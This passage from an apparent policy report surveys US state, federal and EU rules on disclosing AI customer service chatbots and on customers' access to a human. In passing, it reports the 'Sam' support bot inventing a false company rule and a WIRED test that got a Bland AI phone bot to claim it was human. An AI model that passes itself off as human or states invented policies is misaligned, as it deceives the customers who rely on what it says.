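The transfer rule covers any for-profit business, whatever its size, and is not limited to opening hours. Read literally, it would require a plumber who uses an AI answering service at night to have a person awake to take over. The FTC could exempt types of business, but only in "exceptionally compelling" circumstances.

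The bill's part on jobs has a less obvious gap. An employer with at least 50 call-centre workers would have to give the Secretary of Labor 120 days' notice before moving the work abroad. The government would put the employer on a public list for up to five years, and the employer would lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans. This comes close to advance notice of a change, but it applies only to offshoring, so an employer that replaced the same workers with software would not be listed. The bill does call for a report on jobs lost to AI, but only in call-centre work for the federal government.

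Gallego and Justice introduced the bill on 29 July 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. In June 2026, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2495* (2025), a page on the tracker LegiPlex, listed no later step except a matching bill in the House. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's AB 1609

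California went further on 28 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 in a batch of bills meant to reduce everyday annoyances and promised people "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*AB 1609* (2026), whose signed text is reproduced by the legislative tracker GovBuddy, covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as a human. They must also give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, so an obviously robotic chatbot needs no label. The notice must come in the medium of the conversation,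 so a notice on a website would not be enough for a phone call. The Australian radio code, by contrast, accepts a notice on a website.

California's 2018 bot law already prohibited companies from using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people into a purchase, but only if the company meant to mislead them. AB 1609 removes the intent requirement. Cursor, for instance, might have said that it never meant anyone to think "Sam" was a person, but under the new rule it would matter only whether a reasonable customer was likely to think so.

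AB 1609 also requires companies, during business hours, to give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to set an appointment within one business day. Once the customer has reached a person, the company must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

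Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation.

The person at the other end need only be an employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service. That person may be abroad and does not need the authority to change a result. An agent who can only read out the chatbot's decision would apparently satisfy the law, although that falls short of human review. The law also does not require a decision notice or a change notice. A company can replace its whole refunds department with software and comply, as long as it labels the chatbot where necessary and keeps enough people to take the requests.

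### How five minutes became fifteen

The January version of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's bill was much stricter and would have guaranteed a live representative within five minutes, by chat or phone, according to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill and criticised the March text in detail in an April letter (CalChamber, 2026). Zbur had rewritten the bill by the time of that month's hearing, and the new "good faith" wording significantly reduced the burden on companies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026).

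| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | Good-faith limit of one hour | Good-faith limit of one hour |
| Phone service | Apparently required of every covered company | Customer chooses text, email or phone | Not required of a company that has none on 1 January 2027 |
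| AI notice | In plain language, available throughout, repeated aloud on request | Clear and conspicuous | Clear and conspicuous, in the medium of the conversation |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation, for a pattern of violations | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |

The legislature weakened the notice as well as the time limit. Under the March text, a caller who missed the opening sentence could have had it repeated. The signed law contains no such right, though a chatbot that claims to be human when asked would break the ban on posing as one. The April version would also have required companies to tell customers how long they could expect to wait, but the signed law does not.

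The bill kept changing over the summer, but its size threshold, 15-minute target, penalties and appointment deadline are the same in the signed law as in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 30 June. The analysis mistakenly gives the deadline as one hour in its opening summary, but the provisions it lists later set one business day.

The June text required the button or command for reaching a person to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous". The signed law requires only a simple one and accepts any commonly understood command, prompt or menu choice, so a company may leave customers to work out that they should type "agent". It also exempts email, web forms and voicemail from the 15-minute target, lets pharmacies return a call within one business hour instead, and excuses companies during emergencies and network outages.

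The June version excused companies from providing phone service if they had none on 1 January 2026, and the signed law moved the date to 1 January 2027. A company that had a phone line when Newsom signed the bill could close it by the end of the year and still use the exemption if customers could promptly reach a person some other way.

One change favoured customers. The June test for a notice was whether a reasonable person "would be misled". The final test is whether that person "is likely to be misled", which should be a little easier for a prosecutor to prove.

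### The arguments over a right to a person

CWA's District 9, which sponsored the bill, argued that customers get stuck in loops of scripted answers, which can do real damage when the problem is a prescription or a disputed debt. It also argued that companies are replacing workers who can solve complicated problems with software that cannot. The union has an interest in the bill, since a duty to keep people available protects some of its members' jobs. Its complaint about loops could still be right, and Klarna's chief executive, who had the opposite interest, had come to much the same view of quality.

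Public opinion is on the union's side, at least about the chatbots people have used so far. The Senate committee's analysis opens with the claim that "everybody hates them", and cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. The survey dates from 2024, was run by a company in the industry, and asked people to estimate how long they would wait. Still, if it is roughly right, most customers will give up before the 15-minute limit. The original five-minute limit was much closer to what people said they would accept.

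CalChamber objected that strict time limits would make service worse, because agents would rush to get to the next caller and make mistakes. Its best example was a caller who claims to be a dead customer's executor and wants to move a pension. The agent has to check the death, the caller's identity and the legal papers, and hurrying those checks would help fraudsters. This is a strong objection to a ten-minute cap on hold time, but a much weaker one to a good-faith target of an hour.

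By June the coalition had won many concessions, but CalChamber (2026) still opposed the bill. It wanted up to 48 hours for callbacks, smaller fines and a chance for companies to correct a first violation before paying anything. It also wanted the duty to apply only if the chatbot had failed to solve the problem. The legislature rightly refused that change, which would have let companies decide whether their own chatbots had failed, and under the signed law the customer only has to ask.

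Internet Works, an association of online companies, complained to the Senate committee that the bill treated a free app like a paid subscription and would require phone support. The text the committee was considering already excluded free versions of paid services and exempted companies without phone lines, so neither objection applied. The association's worry that companies will drop useful AI tools is more reasonable, but the bill would require large companies' phone lines to offer a route to a human whether or not they use a chatbot, so dropping the chatbot would not exempt them.

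The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the five-minute version of the bill in its testimony, *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that demand rises and falls through the day and that companies use chatbots partly to absorb the peaks. It proposed a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or a machine. This applies the equal-outcomes claim to the question of access to a human. Yet Reason wanted to keep the bill's disclosure requirements, and CalChamber complained about the notice mainly because its wording went beyond the 2018 law. Both objected far more to the cost of keeping people available than to telling customers they were dealing with a machine.

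A standard based on solved problems would depend on somebody measuring them honestly. Klarna's and Commonwealth Bank's first figures were both about results, and both companies later had to reconsider. Reason made a similar point about the time limit, noting that companies did not have to log or report how long customers waited, so a prosecutor would have to prove repeated violations from complaints alone. The signed law does not require logging either, and it dropped the complaint process that the March version required.

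In practice, much may depend on the companies that sell customer service software. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a person into their AI products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Zendesk has stopped charging for chatbot conversations that a human finishes.

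## California's 2018 bot law and the state laws after it

California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, was the first American statute on undisclosed bots. It did little for the customers of automated help desks, because its sponsors were mainly worried about fake social media accounts. The state's AB 1609 later replaced SB 1001's test for when a chatbot needs a label with a much stronger one. Other states have since passed their own laws, with different conditions for when a company must tell customers they are dealing with a machine.

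### A red flag for machines

The AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a general duty of disclosure before any state had one. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) wrote that autonomous systems should be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and should identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. The title refers to Alan Turing, who in 1950 suggested testing whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation, and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of motor vehicles.

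Walsh conceded that the 1865 act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1896. Walsh still thought the public had a right to a warning while a technology was new, and he accepted that lawmakers might repeal a disclosure law once AI systems were common.

Walsh suggested that self-driving cars might need special plates or a flashing magenta light, an idea close to today's turquoise lamps. Walsh also wondered whether listeners should know that a sports commentator who sounds like a famous footballer is a computer. CADA's listeners faced a similar question ten years later. The paper ends with an imagined phone greeting that tells callers they have reached an AI bot and can press 1 for a real person.

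Walsh's best argument is that people quickly credit software with abilities it lacks, so they can mistake it for a person long before it can do what a person does. A customer who thinks a person wrote a reply will also assume that the person understood the question and knew the company's rules.

In May 2018 Google showed how convincing such software had become. At its developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, a system that makes phone calls for its user. In one, Duplex booked a haircut, saying "mm-hmm" in the right place, and the salon employee had no idea that the caller was software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. The roles were the reverse of those at an automated help desk, where the business uses the software and the customer may not know.

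SB 1001 was already before the California Senate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), an analysis for a hearing that April, is almost entirely about social media. It describes a company that sold automated followers to celebrities and politicians, and bots that posted in support of Donald Trump before the 2016 election. Businesses that talk to their own customers come up mainly in a proposed exemption.

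### What SB 1001 prohibits

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. A prosecutor has to prove all of these conditions.

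California's 2018 law defines a "bot" as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (ABTL, 2019), the lawyer Richard Schwartz notes that a customer service account might fall outside this definition if an employee takes over after a few automated questions.

"Online" means on any public-facing website or app, so an ordinary phone call is probably not covered. The law seems to cover a bot on a small shop's website, although Schwartz and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, both wrote that it applies only to platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the ban never uses. The term appears only in a clause relieving the platforms' service providers of any duty.

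The law applies only if the operator intends both to mislead people about what the bot is and to deceive them about what it tells them. It therefore does not cover a bot that passes for a person but gives accurate information.

Under SB 1001, an operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable, but one who never meant to deceive anybody has no duty to disclose it. Duplex's call to the salon would probably have been lawful even under SB 1001, because it took place by phone rather than online and the user actually wanted a haircut.

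### A help desk that changes overnight

Suppose a furniture retailer replaces the twelve people who answer questions in its website's chat window with a chatbot. The window looks the same, and the replies are signed "Emma", the name of one of the twelve. A customer who has already paid for a sofa asks when it will arrive, and the chatbot correctly answers "Thursday".

The chatbot is online and no person writes its replies. The signature is some evidence that the retailer wanted customers to think they were talking to a person, though the retailer could answer that it had only kept a familiar name. But the sofa does arrive on Thursday, so the retailer has not deceived the customer about the content of the message. It also wasn't trying to make a sale, because the customer had already bought the sofa. The retailer has probably not broken SB 1001, and probably would not have even if the customer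 had asked whether Emma was a person and the chatbot had said yes.

The law would apply if the retailer had set up the chatbot to tell shoppers, falsely, that only one sofa was left. It is harder to apply to Cursor's "Sam". The company did not know that the bot had made up a false rule, so it is hard to see how anyone knowingly deceived the customers.

Some lawyers read the law more broadly. Sampson and Van Eecke wrote in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that its commercial part "has generally been interpreted to include any customer service-related bot". That reading is sensible for a cautious company, because a service chat can easily turn into a sale. But even under that reading, a violation still requires proof of a knowing deception about the content.

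The Senate committee proposed a version in 2018 that would probably have covered the retailer. It presumed an intent to mislead unless the operator disclosed the bot, and it applied whether or not a sale or a vote was involved. It also exempted business bots if customers had opted in after a clear notice. The legislature adopted neither the presumption nor the exemption, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the narrower bill on 28 September 2018.

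### Who enforces it

SB 1001 specifies no penalty and no enforcer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) expected the attorney general, and perhaps local prosecutors, to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Customers have no explicit right to sue under SB 1001, though Schwartz thought they could sue for fraud on the same facts.

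Legislators did not expect much enforcement. Schwartz quotes an official estimate that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice "tens of thousands of dollars", and reads this as less than the cost of one full-time lawyer a year. There seem to be no reported cases of enforcement since the law took effect in July 2019, though a warning letter or quiet settlement might never have become public. People fooled by a bot don't complain about it, and a prosecutor who did hear of a case would still have to prove what the operator intended.

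### The free-speech objection

SB 1001 is narrow largely because of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The original bill targeted all bots that misled people about being human, and it gave large platforms 72 hours to investigate any account that users reported. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, EFF (2018) argued that bots often carry the speech of the people who program them, such as a bot that posts poetry on Twitter or one that pokes fun at people who can't resist an argument. Disclosure would spoil art that depends on the audience not knowing whether a person is behind it.

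EFF also worried about anonymity. Platforms that had to decide whether an account was a bot might demand proof of identity from the people behind it, and trolls could report human opponents as bots to silence them. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) raised similar concerns about unmasking speakers and laying the groundwork for censorship, and added that bot disclosure laws fit poorly with the goals states give for them.

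The narrower bill addressed most of these objections. After legislators removed the reporting system and limited the ban to sales and votes, EFF called the result "a crucial victory". *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment, noted that no American court had yet ruled on bot speech and concluded that SB 1001 would probably survive a challenge. It considered the political part of the law more vulnerable than the commercial part, which it recommended expanding.

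The argument returned in 2025, when Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed requiring all bots to disclose what they are and to answer truthfully when asked. EFF again objected to a rule covering all bots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) replied that such a rule would require bots to disclose that they are bots without regulating what they talk about. The committee also argued that software trained on huge amounts of text has a looser connection to any human speaker than a program whose answers a person wrote in advance. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

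The committee's second argument is risky for a company in a customer service dispute. A company that claims free-speech protection for its chatbot's replies has to accept them as its own, and the customer usually wants the company to stand by those replies. *I Smell a Bot* makes the related point that an operator who claims enough control over a bot to be its speaker may help to prove the intent that SB 1001 requires.

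The free-speech objection is much weaker for a help desk than for a poem. The retailer has no anonymity to protect, and its message about the sofa loses nothing if customers know that software wrote it. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has also allowed states to make businesses include purely factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising, as long as the burden is reasonable. Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, warned that commercial speech can be hard to distinguish from other speech. That is true on social media, but a chat window on a retailer's own website is plainly commercial.

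### What later laws chose as a trigger

Maine's legislature left out the intent requirement. Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), a business must clearly notify consumers if its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human. The law covers text and voice, so it applies to phone lines. Nobody has to prove that a customer was misled or harmed, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). A violation is an unfair trade practice, for which CompliancePoint's *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law* gives a maximum penalty of $1,000. AB 1609 has nearly the same test but covers only large companies, while Maine's law has no size threshold.

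According to DLA Piper, New Jersey requires anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate to disclose it at the start of the conversation. The rule doesn't clearly cover a customer's question about a sofa they have already bought.

In Utah, a seller that uses generative AI, the kind that writes its own replies, must say so if a customer asks, unless it has already clearly disclosed this. Members of professions the state regulates must disclose their use of it at the start of high-risk dealings with clients.

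The rule for sellers helps only customers who are suspicious enough to ask, but it does forbid a false answer. In 2024 the technology magazine WIRED tested a Bland AI phone bot in a mock call from a dermatologist's office and easily got it to claim that it was human.

Colorado has passed the most complicated rules and already replaced some of them. Its 2024 AI Act included a duty to tell consumers they were dealing with AI unless this was obvious, but the act never took effect (Ropes & Gray, 2026). On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

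Colorado's new law covers decisions rather than conversations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an organisation must give notice when software "materially influences" a decision about, for example, someone's job, loan, insurance or public benefits. A prominent notice where customers deal with the organisation is enough. The organisation must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and the person affected can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Software that only provides information is exempt, so Emma would need no label.

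Under Colorado's strict definition of human review, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and must not simply defer to the software. A clerk who approves 400 refund drafts a shift would fail that test. The review gives people a way to reach a human, but only after an unfavourable decision and only if they ask for it.

A separate Colorado chatbot law, HB 26-1263, takes effect on the same day. It requires operators to tell users that a conversational AI service is AI, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) lists many exceptions, including commerce-related assistance, so the law probably doesn't cover ordinary shop chatbots.

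The rules for both Colorado laws were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for another year to comply. The attorney general's office had kept the January date and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

Since January 2026, a Texas law has required government agencies to tell consumers, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI, even when this would be obvious (Texas Legislature, 2025). A new bill, HB 914 by Representative Suleman Lalani, would extend the duty to businesses from 1 September 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. If it passes as filed, Texas companies will have a simpler duty than companies in Maine, because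 they will not have to judge whether customers are likely to be misled.

| Law | When a notice is due | Would Emma need one? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | The operator intends to deceive people to win a sale or vote | Probably not | In force since July 2019 |
| New Jersey | A bot takes part in selling or advertising goods or property | Unclear, as the sale is over | In force |
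| Maine | A reasonable consumer may take the bot for a person | Yes | In force since September 2025 |
| Utah, sellers | The customer asks | Only if asked | In force |
| Utah, regulated professions | High-risk dealings with clients | No | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences an important decision | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Someone uses a conversational AI service | Probably not | Starts 1 January 2027 |
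| Texas, agencies | A government AI system interacts with a consumer | No, as the retailer is private | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas HB 914 | A business's AI system interacts with a consumer | Yes | Proposed |

Federal law offers weaker protection nationwide. According to DLA Piper, a company may have to disclose a chatbot under the general ban on deceptive practices, but only if the chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what the customer does about a product. A customer who would have asked for a person had they known might have a case, but one who only wanted a delivery date probably would not.

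### When a clinician has read the message

California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to add a notice when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, and to explain how the patient can reach a person. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

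The notice is not required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410. This is true even if AI wrote the whole message. The duty to notify patients therefore applies only when no human has reviewed the message, which is almost the same as the distinction between a staffed service and a fully automated one.

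Suppose a patient asks through a clinic's website whether to stop taking a blood pressure pill before having a tooth pulled, and software drafts an answer. If a nurse reads the draft, corrects the dose and sends it, the patient sees an ordinary message, but if the software sends the draft directly, the patient also sees a notice and a way to contact staff. The patient can therefore tell whether anyone qualified has checked the answer, which matters most in deciding how far to trust it.

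AB 3030 also gives clinics a reason to keep a reviewer, since reviewed messages don't need a label that might worry patients. But the law sets no minimum review time and, unlike Colorado's new law, does not define a proper review, so messages can go out unlabelled even if a nurse spends only five seconds on each draft.

Wilson agreed to limit AB 410 to bots that operate without human oversight, which the committee said would bring it into line with AB 3030. Colorado's privacy rules also distinguish between degrees of human involvement. When a company uses profiling to decide on something like a loan or a job, people can opt out if software alone makes the decision or a person merely reviews it. The company can refuse the request if a person is more fully involved, provided it gives certain information about the decision.

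Since January 2026, another California law, AB 489, has barred developers and operators of health chatbots from implying that a licensed clinician is providing care when none is. Unlike AB 3030, which governs messages from a patient's own clinic, AB 489 also applies to apps that have no connection to a clinic.

### Notices tied to a conversation

Apart from Colorado's decision law, the state laws mostly protect people who are exchanging messages with a machine. DLA Piper found that the commercial disclosure laws it reviewed all seemed to cover only one-to-one chats, except for a New York law on computer-generated performers in advertisements. That law excludes audio advertisements, so an advertiser could use a voice like Thy's on New York radio without a label.

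Twelve states also have laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all of them regulate systems that hold ongoing conversations. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Under these laws, a company could let software decide refund claims and answer them by letter without telling customers that the process had become fully automated. The software would not be conversing with customers, and Colorado's law does not cover refund decisions.

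None of the state laws described here requires a service to tell people when it becomes fully automated. AB 3030 comes closest in effect. If a clinic dismisses the nurse who reviewed its AI-written messages, the next message has to say that AI wrote it, and a patient who remembers the earlier ones may realise that something has changed. A new patient would learn that AI wrote the message, but not that a nurse used to review such messages.

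People can read Colorado's notice before they apply, but it would not reveal that a service had become fully automated. From January, an employer whose recruiters rely on software to rank applicants will have to post the notice. If the employer later lets the software reject applicants with no recruiter involved, it can leave the same notice up.

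## The European duty to tell people they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. If the furniture retailer that replaced its chat staff with "Emma" sold sofas in Belgium, Emma would now need to be labelled as AI. The duty applies whether or not the retailer meant to deceive anyone or was trying to make a sale, and even if the customer's sofa arrived as promised.

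The AI Act dates from 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Article 50(1) is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published them less than two weeks before the duty began, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). At that point it had approved only their content, and they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give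 the final interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will presumably start from them.

### Who owes the notice

The duty falls on the provider. According to the European Commission's guidelines, in the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name is therefore a provider. If the retailer subscribes to a finished product, the software company is the provider and must give the notice, and the retailer is only a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A retailer that retrains somebody else's system and relaunches it under its own name becomes the provider of the new version. The duty applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers an American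 company with customers in the EU.

This arrangement is efficient, since a software company with a thousand client shops has to build the notice only once, but the notice may not reach the customer. The provider must make sure that people are informed for as long as the system is in service, whoever uses it, so a software company would find it hard to defend a setting that lets shops switch the label off. But a shop that covers the label with a photograph of an employee is a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. To act against the shop, the authorities would probably have to use the EU's general ban on misleading commercial practices.

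Banks and software companies asked for a clearer division of responsibility. In its *Consultation Response* (2026), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents more than 150 banks and other firms, worried that a company could become a provider just by finding its own use for a general-purpose AI product. BSA (2026), a software industry group, wanted the roles of provider and deployer set out more clearly. The examples in the July text settle the simple cases, such as the retailer with a subscription, but cases involving chains of three or four companies will be harder.

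The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots already in service had to comply from that day. The Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, gave older systems extra time, until 2 December, only to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to the authority, so a union or a competitor could complain on behalf of customers who never found out they were dealing with AI. The authority can also act on its own initiative.

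### Four conditions for a notice

The Commission says the duty is meant to let people make informed decisions about what the system tells them, avoid relying on it too much, and adjust their trust to what they are dealing with. Cursor's customers could do none of these because they thought "Sam" was an employee.

The duty applies only if the service uses an AI system that is meant to interact directly with people rather than with other software.

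An out-of-office email or a quick reply that follows fixed rules is automated, but it isn't AI. Interaction means a two-way exchange in which the system responds to what the person says or does. A single question and answer by phone, email or chat is enough, and the machine may start the exchange. A spam filter or a gate that recognises faces does not interact in this sense.

An interaction is usually direct when the system replies straight to the person, in real time or close to it. If a customer asks an employee a question and the employee consults AI software, the customer is dealing with the employee.

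The duty also covers people contacted at work. When an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks for someone, phones a business, it must tell the person who answers that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Google's Duplex would have to disclose both if it phoned a European salon today. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people should build it to identify itself as AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

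Thy, the synthetic radio presenter, would not have needed a notice under Article 50(1), because listeners could not talk to it. But Article 50(4) requires a label on deep fakes, and a voice cloned from a real employee may well count as one.

### What the notice has to look like

A chatbot can comply with a plain sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system". A phone line can open with "This is an AI-powered assistant". The word "assistant" alone is not enough, because the Commission considers it ambiguous, and many human employees are also called assistants.

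Several other common practices fail when a company relies on them alone. One is a clause in the terms and conditions, which few customers read. A site-wide line like "Services on this website use AI" is too general, because a customer in the chat window still doesn't know whether that includes the chat. "This system uses LLMs" (large language models) doesn't tell most people that no human is answering. A musical tone at the start of a call can help someone recognise a machine, but the provider must also disclose this in words.

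Each new person who uses the system must get the notice no later than their first interaction. The Commission expects the notice at least once at the start of each session, and thinks a single prominent one will be enough in most cases.

It expects reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children or elderly people, companion chatbots, and fields where people are more easily misled, like health advice, insurance and complaints handling. Including complaints makes sense because a dispute over a broken washing machine can run to dozens of messages, and by the twentieth a customer may have forgotten the label and taken the chatbot's apology as a sign that somebody at the company has accepted the blame.

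The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Utah's rule for sellers is similar, but the Commission's guidelines also cover conversations that suggest the person is confused. For example, if a customer types "Thanks Emma, hope you get to go home soon", the chatbot should point out that it is software.

### When a machine is obviously a machine

Providers need not give a notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that the other party is an AI system. The Act's standard comes from European consumer law. The provider must work out who is likely to use the system, including people it was not aimed at, and then what an average member of that group would notice. It must also be able to show that its answer is right.

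The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist, since they may still fail to recognise one. A provider also can't rely on the exception if the system is open to a public that includes people, such as children or those with cognitive disabilities, who are less likely to realise they are dealing with a machine. The remaining exceptions are mostly specialised, such as a system that helps trained doctors with diagnoses or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game.

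The Commission lists code assistants sold only to professional developers as obviously AI, because developers don't expect a human to be completing their code. But it names help desks among the places where people may mistake AI replies for human ones. A company that makes programming software would therefore not need to tell developers that its code assistant is AI, but it would need to tell them if AI wrote a customer support email signed "Sam".

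The European duty is stricter than California's AB 1609, under which a clumsy chatbot with a robot's name and a cartoon face could probably go unlabelled. In Europe, leaving it unlabelled would be risky and would save its provider almost nothing.

AFME raised the case of voice assistants that start out sounding robotic and become more human with later updates. Vocal tone is one of the factors in the Commission's test, so an assistant could lose the exception through a routine software update without anyone noticing the legal effect. The July text doesn't address this gradual change. A provider can avoid the problem by labelling the robotic voice from the start.

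### When a person is involved

The Commission does not accept employee supervision as a reason to leave a chatbot unlabelled if the employees merely could step in. If a supervisor watches twenty chats and takes over one that goes wrong, the customers in the other nineteen are still talking to software and need the notice.

When staff and AI both reply to a customer in the same conversation, the provider must disclose which replies come from AI. The exception is replies that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the customer's main contact, so approving drafts in the background is not enough.

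The guidelines do not define a proper review of a chat reply, but their section on AI-written articles about matters of public interest contains a hint. Those articles also need no label after human review, though only skimming the grammar of an article that AI wrote and edited is not enough to qualify. By analogy, an employee who corrects the spelling of a refund decision without looking at the order has not properly reviewed it.

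A regulator cannot settle the question from review time alone. The refund clerk with 72 seconds per draft could easily check a delivery date, but would struggle to judge whether a partial refund was fair. The regulator would also need to know whether the software sends a reply by itself if the employee doesn't react.

California's AB 3030 draws a similar boundary for health messages, and both rules depend on whether anyone checks that the reviewing is real.

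### Four services under the rule

The rule can be tested on four ordinary services.

| Service | Notice under Article 50(1)? | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support chatbot on a shop's website | Yes | It meets all four conditions and is not obviously a machine | An employee properly reviews and sends every reply |
| An employee who answers customers with the help of AI drafts | No | The customer is dealing with the employee | The drafts go out without a proper review |
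| A phone menu with fixed options, such as "press 1 for billing" | No | It follows rules and is not an AI system | An AI voice assistant takes over from the menu |
| Software that decides refunds and pays them, with no conversation | No | The customer never interacts with it | The software also answers the customer's questions |

The duty applies to AI rather than to automation in general. A bank's phone menu may read out a balance or block a stolen card with no employee involved, but the bank doesn't have to tell callers that the service is fully automated. Few callers would want to be told, because people don't mistake a menu for a person.

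The refund software is more troubling. Suppose a customer returns a €60 lamp with a scratched base, and the software refunds €18. The customer sees only the payment. This resembles the back-office decision systems that the Commission excludes from the duty because people see the result but cannot interact with the system. The shop must label a chatbot that gives its opening hours, but not the software that decides how much money a customer gets back.

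A small change to the refund service could bring it under the rule. If the software emails the customer an explanation of the deduction and answers the customer's reply, that is a conversation, and the service must give notice. The rule is less clear if the customer fills in a complaint form and the software sends one individually written answer. The Commission counts a single question and reply as an interaction and mentions email as one of the channels, so it is safer to assume that this customer should get a notice too. A standard letter with the amount filled in looks more like a bare result.

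This gives companies that want to avoid labelling an odd incentive to offer customers a worse service, because a refund system that explains less is less likely to need a label.

### Notices about decisions

Another part of the AI Act, Article 26(11), requires a decision notice, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, scores people for loans or determines whether they qualify for public benefits. An organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is using the system. Here the duty falls on the deployer, which makes sense because an employer, unlike the software company, knows who its applicants are.

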